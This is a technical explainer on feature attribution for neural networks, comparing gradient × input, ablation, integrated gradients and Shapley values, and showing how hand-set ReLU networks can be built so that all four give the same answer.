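# Hand-set test networks on which gradient, ablation and Shapley attributions agree

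## Three ways to credit an input, and why they can differ on a known network

Feature attribution divides a machine learning model's output for one case among its inputs, or *features*. The resulting attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature. For a loan refusal, one number might show how much came from the applicant's income and another how much came from an old bankruptcy. Data scientists use attributions to check what a model relies on and to explain its decisions to customers. Dozens of methods produce them, many designed for neural networks, whose inner workings are hard to read directly.

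If one of these methods returns an odd list for a trained network, the method may be faulty, or the network may have learned something odd. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raised this difficulty in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* and could not think of an empirical test that separated the two cases. A *hand-set network* avoids the problem because its designer picks every weight instead of training the network, so there is no doubt about what it computes. The methods still often return different lists for such a network, even when it is small enough to work through on paper.

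### Networks, contributions and reference values

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction, from the inputs through one or more layers of units to an output, with no loops. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple function to the total. A very common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

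ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU unit has two states. When its total is positive, the unit is open and its output changes one for one with the total. When its total is negative, the unit is *saturated* and its output stays at zero even if the inputs change slightly. As long as no unit switches state, the network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant.

To say that a feature added 0.5 to a network's output is to compare the actual output with what it would have been without that feature. Every input must hold some number, so an absent feature needs one too. This number is the feature's *reference value*, which much of the literature calls the baseline. For pictures, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents an attribution method called DeepLIFT,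 uses zeros for handwritten digits because the background of those images is zero. For DNA sequences, it uses the background frequencies of the four letters.

The choice of reference value can greatly change how much credit a feature gets. For a linear model with independent features, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gives each feature its weight times its distance from its average. A feature at its average therefore gets no credit, however large its weight, but the same feature could get the most credit if the reference were zero.

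### Four definitions

The three basic ways to credit an input are to measure the slope of the output, remove the input, or average its effect over many situations. Averaging has two common versions, so there are four definitions. Below, f is the function the network computes, x is the actual input, r is the reference input, and xᵢ and rᵢ are their entries for feature i.

*Gradient × input* takes the slope of the output in one feature, measured at the actual input, and multiplies it by the feature's distance from its reference value:

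(xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x)

With a zero reference, this is the slope times the input's value, which gives the method its name. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes it as a first-order approximation of the change in output when the input is set to zero. The approximation assumes that the slope at x stays the same all the way back to r.

*Ablation*, or occlusion, makes the replacement and runs the network again:

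f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by rᵢ)

*Integrated gradients*, the method Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, replaces the single slope with an average. All the features move together in a straight line from their reference values to their actual values, and the method averages the slope in feature i along the way:

(xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(r + α(x − r)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input.

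The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Start with every feature at its reference value and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in some order. When feature i has its turn, note how far the output jumps. The Shapley value is the average of that jump over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values, the formula for n features is

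φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

with the sum running over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley, to keep it apart from versions that fill in absent features from data and can give credit to features the model never uses. "Shapley value" will mean the baseline version here.

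Integrated gradients and the Shapley value satisfy completeness, meaning that their attributions add up to f(x) − f(r), the change in output between reference and input. Gradient × input and ablation don't guarantee this, but they require little computation. Gradient × input needs one forward and one backward pass, and ablation needs one extra run per feature. Integrated gradients takes between 20 and 300 gradient evaluations, by its inventors' estimate, and an exact Shapley value requires the output for all 2ⁿ sets of the n features. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider computing exact Shapley values generally infeasible beyond about 20 features.

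### A sum with a ceiling

Take a network with two inputs and one hidden unit:

y = 1.5 − ReLU(1.5 − x₁ − x₂)

The hidden unit has weights −1 and −1 and bias 1.5. The output has weight −1 and bias 1.5. For the inputs used here, the network adds x₁ and x₂ and caps the result at 1.5, so it outputs 1.5 when both inputs are 1.

Let the input be (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0). The output is 0 when both features are 0, 1 when exactly one is 1, and 1.5 when both are 1. How much did x₁ contribute?

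- Gradient × input: at (1, 1) the hidden unit's total is 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, so the unit is saturated and its slope is 0. The only route from x₁ to y runs through that unit, so the slope of y in x₁ is (−1) · 0 · (−1) = 0. The attribution is 0.
- Ablation: with x₁ at 0 and x₂ at 1, the output is 1. The attribution is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5.
- Shapley value: if x₁ goes first, the output rises from 0 to 1, a jump of 1. If x₁ goes second, it rises from 1 to 1.5, a jump of 0.5. The average is 0.75.
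- Integrated gradients: on the straight line both inputs equal α, and the hidden unit's total is 1.5 − 2α, which stays positive until α reaches 0.75. The slope in x₁ is 1 for three quarters of the way and 0 for the rest, so the attribution is again 0.75.

The network is symmetric in its two inputs, so x₂ gets the same attributions as x₁. The attributions for both inputs sum to 0 for gradient × input, 1 for ablation, and 1.5 for the other two methods. The actual change in output is 1.5.

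The three attributions differ because they measure different things. All five numbers in the network are known, anyone can check the arithmetic, and each result is correct. The gradient is 0 because the jug is already overflowing, so a drop more or less from the first person would not change the level. Ablation gives 0.5 because the level would be half a litre lower if the first person had stayed away. Shapley gives 0.75 because it splits the water evenly between two people who did the same thing. Until someone decides which of these they want to know, there is no fact about which attribution is right. The 0 is exact as a slope, but as an approximation to removing the feature, which is how *Not Just a Black Box* describes it, it misses the whole 0.5.

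Saturation and interaction both contribute to the disagreement in the example. Sundararajan and colleagues isolate saturation with a one-input network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), at x = 2 with reference 0. The output rises from 0 to 1, but the slope at 2 is zero, so gradient × input gives 0. The other three definitions all give 1, because with a single feature each reduces to f(x) − f(r). Saturation alone can therefore make gradient × input differ from the rest. Ablation and the Shapley value differ only when there is a second feature and an *interaction*, a part of the output that depends on both features jointly and that no sum of single-feature terms can reproduce. In the jug, the amount one person's litre adds depends on whether the other has already poured.

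All four definitions can be seen as sampling the same slope in different places. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that ablation, too, equals a distance times an average slope, taken as one feature varies and the others stay at their actual values. On the square with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), suppose the output rises with slope 1 in each feature below the line x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 and is flat above it. Gradient × input uses the slope at (1, 1), where the output is flat. Ablation of x₁ averages the slope along the top edge, half of which is sloped and half flat. Integrated gradients averages it along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The Shapley value of x₁ averages the result for the top edge with that for the bottom edge, where the slope is 1 throughout.

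Requiring completeness rules out 0 and 0.5 for the capped sum and leaves a single answer, but completeness doesn't always single out one answer. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree on the capped sum only because its two inputs are interchangeable, so each must get half. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with a zero reference, integrated gradients gives x₁ the entire change of 1, while the Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, called a preference between these two results "somewhat subjective".

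Changing the reference while keeping the method fixed can have just as large an effect. Sarpong and Commey take the product x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1). With reference (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature one half. With reference (1, 0), it gives (0, 1), because only x₂ differs from its reference.

### The slope on its own

Many programs report the raw gradient, the slope without the multiplication by distance, and it is easy to take it for an attribution. Ancona and colleagues have a good example of why one shouldn't. A linear model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

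C = 1.05 · x₁ + 10 · x₂

Suppose the person puts 100,000 dollars into the first investment and 1,000 into the second. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment looks almost ten times as important. But the first contributes 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second 10,000, for a total of 115,000. (The paper misprints the second contribution as 1,000, although its total is correct.) The investor can use the slopes to decide where to put the next dollar, but needs the products, slope times amount invested, to see where the final capital came from. The two rankings are opposite even though the model has no saturation or interaction. With a zero reference, gradient × input, ablation, integrated gradients and the Shapley value all give the products, 105,000 and 10,000.

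Both kinds of disagreement occur in ordinary work. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. The researchers then ran six methods on models for four datasets, including COMPAS, which covers criminal defendants and a risk score for reoffending. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods showed negative rank correlation on multiple defendants, meaning that the two methods tended to order the features in opposite ways. The raw gradient disagreed strongly with gradient × input, as the example of the two investments would suggest, while gradient × input and integrated gradients agreed well. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright (2024) reproduced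 the COMPAS disagreement and attributed most of it to differing reference values. Reference values can't be the full explanation, since all four definitions use the same reference in the capped sum, and their simulations left out interactions. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) support Koenen and Wright's broader point that the methods measure different things. For *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, they trained a ReLU network to forecast a small chaotic system and used the system's known equations to derive separate reference explanations for each family of methods. They too concluded that the families address distinct questions.

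### Choosing a network on which the definitions cannot differ

Whoever sets the weights also decides whether the definitions have room to come apart. The capped sum is a variation on a network that Shrikumar and colleagues drew with the ceiling at 1, and moving the ceiling is enough to change the whole picture. These are the attributions to each feature at (1, 1), with reference (0, 0):

| Ceiling | Gradient × input | Ablation | Integrated gradients | Shapley value | Total change in output |
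|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the ceiling at 3, the hidden unit stays active over the entire square between reference and input. The network still contains a ReLU, but it computes x₁ + x₂ throughout the square, so the slope is the same wherever a method samples it. Ancona and colleagues proved that all the methods they compared coincide on a model that behaves linearly, and similar reasoning gives the exact conditions under which the four definitions agree. On a network that meets those conditions, we can mark an answer right or wrong without first choosing a definition. If a program meant to compute any of the four returns something other than (1, 1) for the last row, it has a bug, its approximation is poor, or it is using a different reference value.

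## The conditions that force the answers to agree

With its ceiling at 3, the capped sum computes x₁ + x₂ at every point between the reference and the input. The four definitions must agree because this function has two properties. It is *additive*, meaning it is a sum of terms that each depend on only one feature, and each term is a straight line. Additivity alone is enough for ablation, the Shapley value and integrated gradients to agree. For gradient × input to agree with them, the terms must also be straight lines.

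### Additive functions

An additive function of n features has the form

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

where c is a constant and each gᵢ may be any curve. If feature i moves from its reference value to its actual value while the other features stay put, only the term gᵢ changes, so the output changes by

gᵢ(xᵢ) − gᵢ(rᵢ)

The values of the other features make no difference to this number. Ablation measures it with all the others at their actual values. For the Shapley value, feature i joins at a different point in each order, but the output jumps by the same amount each time, and the average of identical jumps is that same jump. The two definitions therefore agree for any fixed reference value, as long as both use the same one. (Shapley values that draw absent features from a data distribution need a further condition on the data.)

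Integrated gradients also gives this number. In an additive function, the slope in feature i depends only on xᵢ, so integrating it from rᵢ to xᵢ gives the total change in gᵢ.

For the function x₁² + x₂ at (3, 2) with reference (0, 0), ablation, the Shapley value and integrated gradients all attribute 9 to x₁ and 2 to x₂. Gradient × input multiplies a slope of 6 by a distance of 3 and attributes 18 to x₁, twice the true change in the output. If the reference for x₁ is 1 instead of 0, the first three methods attribute 8 to x₁ and gradient × input attributes 12.

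### Straight lines between reference and input

If gᵢ is a straight line with slope wᵢ between rᵢ and xᵢ, the slope at the input is also the average slope since the reference. Gradient × input then joins the other three definitions, and all four give feature i

wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) treats this as the natural answer for a linear function. The constant c drops out, so biases that only shift the output get no credit.

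For the definitions to agree, the function has to be linear only between the reference and the input. An example is y = ReLU(x) with reference 0. At x = 2 the slope is 1 and every definition gives 2. At x = −2 the slope is 0, the output is the same as at the reference, and every definition gives 0. The function's kink is at the reference, so no path from the reference to an input crosses it. If the reference is 1 instead, the path to −2 crosses the kink. The output falls from 1 to 0, so three definitions give −1, while gradient × input still gives 0.

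For a network with many inputs, the relevant region is the box of points at which every feature lies between its reference value and its actual value. If no hidden ReLU unit switches state anywhere in the box, the network computes a single weighted sum plus a constant throughout it, and both conditions hold. A designer can arrange this by choosing suitable weights and biases.

### Interaction terms

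When a function isn't additive, there is an exact formula for how far ablation and the Shapley value drift apart. It uses the same v(S) as the Shapley formula, the output with only the features in S at their actual values. The *interaction term* of two features is the change they cause together minus the changes each causes alone:

m({i, j}) = v({i, j}) − v({i}) − v({j}) + v(∅)

For the capped sum with its ceiling at 1.5, this is 1.5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −0.5, the half that the ceiling cuts off. For a set S of any size, the general formula is

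m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

with the sum running over every subset T of S. Game theorists call m(S) the Harsanyi dividend. It is what the features in S add jointly, beyond what all the smaller groups inside S already add. For a single feature, m({i}) is the change when that feature alone leaves its reference value. These terms add back up to the output: v(T) is the sum of m(S) over all sets S inside T, with m(∅) standing for the output at the reference. If the function is additive, every m(S) for two or more features is zero.

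Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, use these terms to put a wide range of attribution methods on one scale. For ablation, the reasoning is short. Removing feature i wipes out every term that involves i and leaves the others untouched, so

ablation of i = Σ m(S), over all S containing i

For the Shapley value, think of one term m(S) and a random order of the features. The term enters the output only when the last member of S joins. Each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each collects an equal share:

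Shapley value of i = Σ m(S)/|S|, over all S containing i

Subtracting one from the other gives

ablation − Shapley value = Σ (1 − 1/|S|) · m(S), over all S containing i

The weight is 0 for a feature on its own, so the disagreement consists only of a weighted sum of interactions. The weight is 1/2 for a pair, 2/3 for a triple, and approaches 1 for large groups. In the capped sum, the pair's interaction is −0.5, and half of that is −0.25, the difference between ablation's 0.5 and the Shapley value's 0.75.

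Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, say there is no single correct share of an interaction to credit to each feature. One can leave interactions out of a feature's score, count them in full for every feature involved, or divide them among the features. A function with interactions has no unique additive explanation that would determine which choice is right.

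### Four definitions, sometimes only two answers

Sun and Sundararajan have an example from purchasing in which the interactions are large. A firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. Between two quarters the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. Spending goes from 4 to 90, a change of 86. With the first quarter as the reference, the amount alone accounts for 1, the price for 44 and the exchange rate for 2. The interaction terms are 11 for amount and price, 0.5 for amount and exchange rate, 22 for price and exchange rate, and 5.5 for all three. The formulas then give these attributions:

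| Definition | Amount | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Ablation | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |
| Shapley value | 8.58 | 62.33 | 15.08 | 86 |

(The last two rows add to 86 before rounding.) Sun and Sundararajan use the gradient figures to show how badly the slopes at the final quarter overshoot. The four definitions also fall into two pairs in the table, because spending is a *multilinear* function, meaning a sum of products in which no feature appears to a power higher than one.

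The output of a multilinear function changes linearly with any one feature when the others stay fixed. Ablation changes one feature at a time, so it always matches gradient × input.

The other pair agree because of a theorem by Guillermo Owen, which *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates. If each feature joins independently with its own probability, the expected output is a multilinear function of those probabilities. Owen showed that the Shapley value of feature i equals the slope of this function in i, averaged along the diagonal on which all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. This is because giving every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1 puts the features in random order, and when a feature arrives at time t, each of the others is already present with probability t. If f is multilinear, it is the same function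 as the expected output, apart from a rescaling of the axes, so integrated gradients computes the same average slope along the diagonal.

Sun and Sundararajan proved that integrated gradients and the Shapley value coincide for a function if and only if it is the sum of a multilinear function and an additive one. On a multilinear function, these two methods always match, however strong the interactions are, and so do gradient × input and ablation. Testing for additivity therefore requires comparing a method from one pair with a method from the other.

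With higher powers, all four methods can give different answers. Sundararajan and Najmi computed integrated gradients and the Shapley value for (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) with a zero reference. The output is 216. Integrated gradients gives 180 for x₁ and 36 for x₂, and the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. Ablation gives 215 and 91, and gradient × input gives 540 and 108. x₁ alone contributes 125, x₂ alone contributes 1, and their interaction contributes the remaining 90. Ablation adds the full 90 to each feature, the Shapley value adds 45 to each, and integrated gradients adds 55 to x₁ and 35 to x₂.

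The uneven split follows from a rule that Deng, Zou and colleagues proved in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023). If the function equals its Taylor series, a sum of products of powers, integrated gradients divides each product in proportion to the exponents. The 90 is the sum of 3x₁²x₂, which is 75, and 3x₁x₂², which is 15. x₁ gets two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15, for a total of 55. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) gives the extreme example of x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂ at (2, 2), where integrated gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value gives it half. The paper finds the uneven split much more equitable, but an even split is also defensible because the output is zero if either feature is zero.

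The Taylor approach has limits for hand-set networks. ReLU networks have kinks, so they have no Taylor series that holds everywhere, and Deng and colleagues suggest reasoning about a smooth substitute. They also fit gradient × input into the scheme only by treating the network as linear. On x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1) with a zero reference, gradient × input gives each feature 1, but every single-feature term of the Taylor series at the reference is zero. The formulas for the other three definitions don't have this problem.

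### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues proposed a test of additivity called *Sensitivity-n*. An attribution satisfies it if, for every group of n features, the group's attributions add up to the change in output when all n features are set to their reference values together. Sensitivity-1 is the definition of ablation. For a network with N inputs, Sensitivity-N is completeness.

Their Proposition 4 covers gradient × input, integrated gradients, ablation, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back layer by layer, dividing it among the units that contributed to it. These methods all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n if and only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task's inputs. In that case they are equivalent. The proposition doesn't cover the Shapley value, but the argument for additive functions shows that it agrees with them too.

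The calculation above proves one direction. If the model is linear and the reference is zero, every method gives feature i its weight times its value, and removing a group of features subtracts exactly those amounts from the output.

The argument for the other direction uses the fact that a method assigns each feature only one number. Sensitivity-1 requires that number to be the feature's ablation value. Sensitivity-2 then requires that removing two features together changes the output by the sum of their ablation values. In the capped sum with its ceiling at 1.5, the ablation values are 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 1, but removing both features changes the output by 1.5, so no pair of numbers can satisfy both requirements. Ancona and colleagues argue that any nonlinear model must contain two features for which these requirements conflict.

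That last step isn't quite right. The function x₁² + x₂ is curved, but it is additive, so its features don't interact, and both ablation and integrated gradients pass for every n. The proposition holds in this case only because it requires all the listed methods to pass, and gradient × input fails by giving 2x₁² instead of x₁². The proposition itself can fail when the function has a kink at the reference. With a zero reference, ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) passes for every method and every n, at both positive and negative inputs, but it is not linear over that whole range. The proposition holds if "behaves linearly" means linearly between the reference and each input, and if the test covers every point of the box between them.

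If a list of attributions passes for every n at a given input, then removing feature i always lowers the output by feature i's attribution, no matter which other features are already gone. So ablation and the Shapley value must both return that list, and every interaction term at that input is zero.

Ancona and colleagues also measured how close trained networks come to this ideal. For each group size, they drew 100 random groups of features, correlated the groups' summed attributions with the changes in output, and averaged the correlation over about a thousand inputs. The methods behaved differently on most networks, and the correlation for ablation fell steadily as the groups grew. The exception was a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 87.3% accuracy. All the methods were equivalent on that network, and the correlation was at its maximum for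 almost every group size, so each word contributed nearly independently of its context.

Correlation is a weaker test than equality. For a sum of squares with a zero reference, gradient × input gives every feature exactly twice its true contribution, but the correlation is still perfect. The exact changes in output can be computed on a hand-set network, so there is no reason to test only for correlation.

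### Agreement at one input

It is tempting to check a designed network by running all four definitions on one input and seeing whether they match. The following function shows why that isn't enough:

f = x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 1.5 · x₁x₂x₃

The reference is zero, and the output at (1, 1, 1) is 1.5. Each slope there is 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, and setting any one feature to zero lowers the output by 0.5, from 1.5 to 1. The function is symmetric in its three features, so the Shapley value and integrated gradients, which satisfy completeness, must also assign 0.5 to each feature.

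| Input | Gradient × input | Ablation | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

All four definitions agree at the first input, and their attributions add up to the total change, even though the function consists only of interactions and any feature on its own produces an output of zero. They agree because the interactions happen to cancel. Each feature belongs to two pairs with a term of 1 and to one triple with a term of −1.5, so the gap between ablation and the Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − (2/3) · 1.5 = 0. At (1, 1, 0) the triple and two of the pairs vanish, and nothing cancels the remaining pair.

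Multiplication isn't essential to the trick. The network

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1) − 0.5 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

has the same output as f whenever every input is 0 or 1, and at (1, 1, 1) all four definitions again give 0.5 per feature.

Sensitivity-2 can detect the cancellation from the single input (1, 1, 1). Removing two features lowers the output by 1.5, but their attributions add up to only 1. A test that checks only single removals and the total would miss the cancellation.

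By the gap formula, ablation and the Shapley value agree on f only at (1, 1, 1) and at inputs where at least two of the three features are zero. A random point in the cube would therefore almost certainly reveal the disagreement. A tester who uses only zeros and ones is much more likely to miss it, because the definitions agree on five of the eight possible inputs.

Four of those five agree trivially, because an interaction cannot show up while the features involved are at their reference values. In *InstaSHAP*, Enouen and Liu (2025) warn that this mistake is especially easy to make with yes-or-no features, whose actual and reference values are often the same. Among other remedies, they suggest coding such features as −1 and 1. With a reference of 0, no feature then equals its reference.

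A network must be additive at an input x if ablation and the Shapley value agree at x and at every input made by resetting some of x's features to their reference values. When all but two features are reset, only that pair's interaction term is left. The gap between the two attributions is half of that term, so the term must be zero. When all but three are reset, the pairs contribute nothing and the gap is two thirds of the triple's term, so that term is zero as well. Repeating the argument for larger sets of features shows that every interaction term at x is zero. This requires agreement at eight inputs for three features, and at 2ⁿ inputs for n features.

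Even this condition covers only the corners of the box between reference and input, while integrated gradients depends on how the function behaves inside the box. The inputs of x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ interact between the corners of the unit square, but the function is zero at all four corners, so ablation and the Shapley value both give zero at each of them. Integrated gradients at (1, 1) gives −1/6 for x₁ and 1/6 for x₂.

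The agreement therefore has to hold throughout the box. If ablation and the Shapley value match at every point in it, the function is additive there. If gradient × input matches them too, every term gᵢ is a straight line, because its slope at each point must equal its average slope between the reference value and that point. A running average that always equals the latest value never changes, so the slope is constant. Additivity and straight-line terms are thus necessary as well as sufficient for agreement over a whole box.

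### Locally linear is not the same as additive

A ReLU network is linear in a small neighbourhood of almost every input, but this does not guarantee that the definitions agree, even locally. Enouen and Liu argue that much of the explainability literature conflates two different claims. The first is that a linear formula approximates the model near an input, and its coefficients give the direction in which the output rises fastest. The gradient gives such a formula, as does LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to a network's outputs around the input. The second claim is that the whole function is a sum of single-feature terms.

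Part of the confusion comes from the word "linearity", which names one of the axioms behind the Shapley value. The axiom applies to the attribution method rather than the model, and requires that the attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of their attributions. Enouen and Liu conclude that Shapley values divide the function's height among the features, and that testing them as if they measured local sensitivity is ill-posed.

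Additivity and local linearity don't imply each other. The capped sum with its ceiling at 1.5 is locally linear at (1, 1) because it is constant near that input, but it isn't additive, and the definitions give 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The function x₁² + x₂ is additive everywhere but isn't linear in any neighbourhood. Linearity throughout the box between reference and input guarantees that the four definitions agree, but this is a much stronger condition than linearity near the input.

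To measure how demanding additivity is in practice, Enouen and Liu propose training an additive model on the same data as the network and comparing the two. When predicting hourly demand for shared bicycles, their network had a normalised squared error of 6.59% and the additive model 17.4%. Adding a few interactions to the additive model, such as the one between the hour and whether it was a working day, reduced its error to 6.23%. For photographs of 200 bird species, a standard image network was right 65.0% of the time, and a version that added up contributions from separate patches of the image was right 33.2% of the time. Enouen and Liu acknowledge that some of this gap may exist because additive image models are hard to train, but the gap is so wide that the image network very likely relies on interactions.

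Training on additive data doesn't guarantee an additive network either. Tan and colleagues generated 50,000 examples from a formula with no interactions. An additive model recovered the formula with a typical error of 0.02, while the error of a network with two hidden layers of 512 units was 0.14. They attribute the difference to the network mixing all its features in every layer, which introduces interactions that the formula doesn't contain. An additive approximation of the network had a slightly lower error, 0.12, which fits that explanation. But most of the error remained without the interactions, so the network must also have got many of the single-feature curves wrong.

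## Setting the weights: additive structure, open units and one path per feature

The simplest network that satisfies the agreement conditions has no hidden layer and outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can reveal few errors in an attribution program. A network that computes the same sum through ReLU units is a more useful test, because implementations of the same method often differ in how they treat hidden units and biases. The simplest model in the *XAI-Units* benchmark (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) is a two-layer ReLU network of this kind.

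### The procedure

1. Choose a target weight wᵢ for each feature, a constant c, and a range from lᵢ to uᵢ that contains both the inputs and the reference value.
2. Give each feature its own hidden unit, hᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ + bᵢ). Set the offset bᵢ to m − lᵢ, where m is a positive safety margin. The unit's total is then at least m everywhere in the range, so the unit stays open.
3. Set the output to y = Σ wᵢhᵢ + c − Σ wᵢbᵢ. The last sum cancels the offsets.
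4. Add a few *decoys*, features that have a hidden unit like the others but an output weight of zero.
5. Attribute y itself, before any softmax or other final squashing function.
6. Compute all four definitions at several inputs and compare each result with wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ).

Extra layers can make the network deeper by passing each hᵢ through another ReLU with weight 1 and no bias. Every hᵢ is already positive, so these layers don't change it, and a ten-layer network has the same correct attribution as a two-layer one.

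### Two designs for one function

Take the function f = 2x₁ − x₂ + 0·x₃, with every feature between −1 and 1. The third feature is a decoy. With a margin of 1, the procedure gives an offset of 2 for each unit:

hᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ + 2)

y = 2h₁ − h₂ + 0·h₃ − 2

We call this the *offset design*. The first layer's weights are the 3 × 3 identity matrix and its biases are (2, 2, 2). The output weights are (2, −1, 0) and the output bias is −2.

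At the input (1, −1, 0.5), the hidden units hold 3, 1 and 2.5, and the output is 6 − 1 − 2 = 3. At the reference (0, 0, 0), all three units hold 2 and the output is 0. The four definitions give the following:

- Gradient × input: the slopes are 2, −1 and 0, and the distances from the reference are 1, −1 and 0.5. The products are (2, 1, 0).
- Ablation: the output falls from 3 to 1 without x₁, falls to 2 without x₂, and stays at 3 without x₃. The attributions are again (2, 1, 0).
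- Integrated gradients: all three units are open along the whole line, so the average slopes are the same as the slopes at the input, and the result is (2, 1, 0).
- Shapley value: x₁ raises the output from 0 to 2 if it goes first and from 1 to 3 if it follows x₂. Its jump is 2 in every order. The jump is always 1 for x₂ and 0 for x₃.

The second way to build f uses no biases. For any number x,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

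because one of the two units carries the size of x and the other is closed. The *paired design* gives each feature such a pair:

y = 2·ReLU(x₁) − 2·ReLU(−x₁) − ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂)

The decoy x₃ also has a pair of units, both with output weights of zero. At (1, −1, 0.5), the open units of x₁ and x₂ are ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(−x₂). They contribute 2 and 1, and all four definitions again give (2, 1, 0).

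The offset design computes f only while every feature stays above −2, which matters for methods that sample outside the box between reference and input. SmoothGrad, for example, averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, about 2.3% of the copies of x₂ = −1 fall below −2, where the unit is closed, so the average slope is about −0.98 instead of −1. A larger margin fixes this, as does the paired design, which computes f for all inputs.

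The paired design has a weak spot at zero, where both units of a pair sit exactly on their kinks. The usual deep learning libraries return 0 for a ReLU's slope there, although the slope of f in x₁ is 2 everywhere. Gradient × input isn't affected when the reference is also zero, because the input's distance from the reference is then zero too. Integrated gradients can be affected, because programs approximate the integral by a sum over a limited number of points. For example, a sum over 20 equal steps that takes the slope at the start of each step includes the reference, so one of its 20 slopes is 0 and the result is (1.9, 0.95, 0).

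Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, found a milder version of this problem when they compared their R package, innsight, with five Python packages on 1,600 untrained networks. Its integrated gradients differed from those of the deeplift package because innsight took the slope at the end of each step and deeplift took it in the middle. On the offset design the slope is the same at every point, so both packages should return the exact answer, even with a single step, and any remaining difference must have another cause.

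### Keeping every unit open

It isn't enough for a unit to be open at the input and at the reference. Consider a single unit that receives two features:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 0.5)

Let the input be (1, −1) and the reference (0, 0). The unit's total is 0.5 at both points and everywhere on the straight line between them, so gradient × input and integrated gradients both give (1, −1). But when ablation resets x₁ to 0, the total becomes −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 and the unit closes. Ablation gives (0.5, −1), and the Shapley value, which also uses the input (0, −1), gives (0.75, −0.75).

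A designer can rule this out with one line of arithmetic per unit. If a unit's total is b + Σ aⱼxⱼ, its lowest value anywhere in the box between the reference r and the input x is

b + Σ min(aⱼrⱼ, aⱼxⱼ)

The total is linear, so its lowest value can be found by setting each feature to its worst value independently of the others. In the example, the lowest value is 0.5 + 0 − 1 = −0.5, so the unit may not stay open. Raising the bias from 0.5 to 1.5 raises the lowest value to 0.5, and all four definitions then give (1, −1).

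Replacing rⱼ and xⱼ in the formula with the ends of the range, lⱼ and uⱼ, covers every permitted input and reference at once. For the offset design this gives 2 − 1 = 1. Every mixture of reference and actual values that ablation or the Shapley value can produce lies in the permitted range, as does the path of integrated gradients, so no unit closes.

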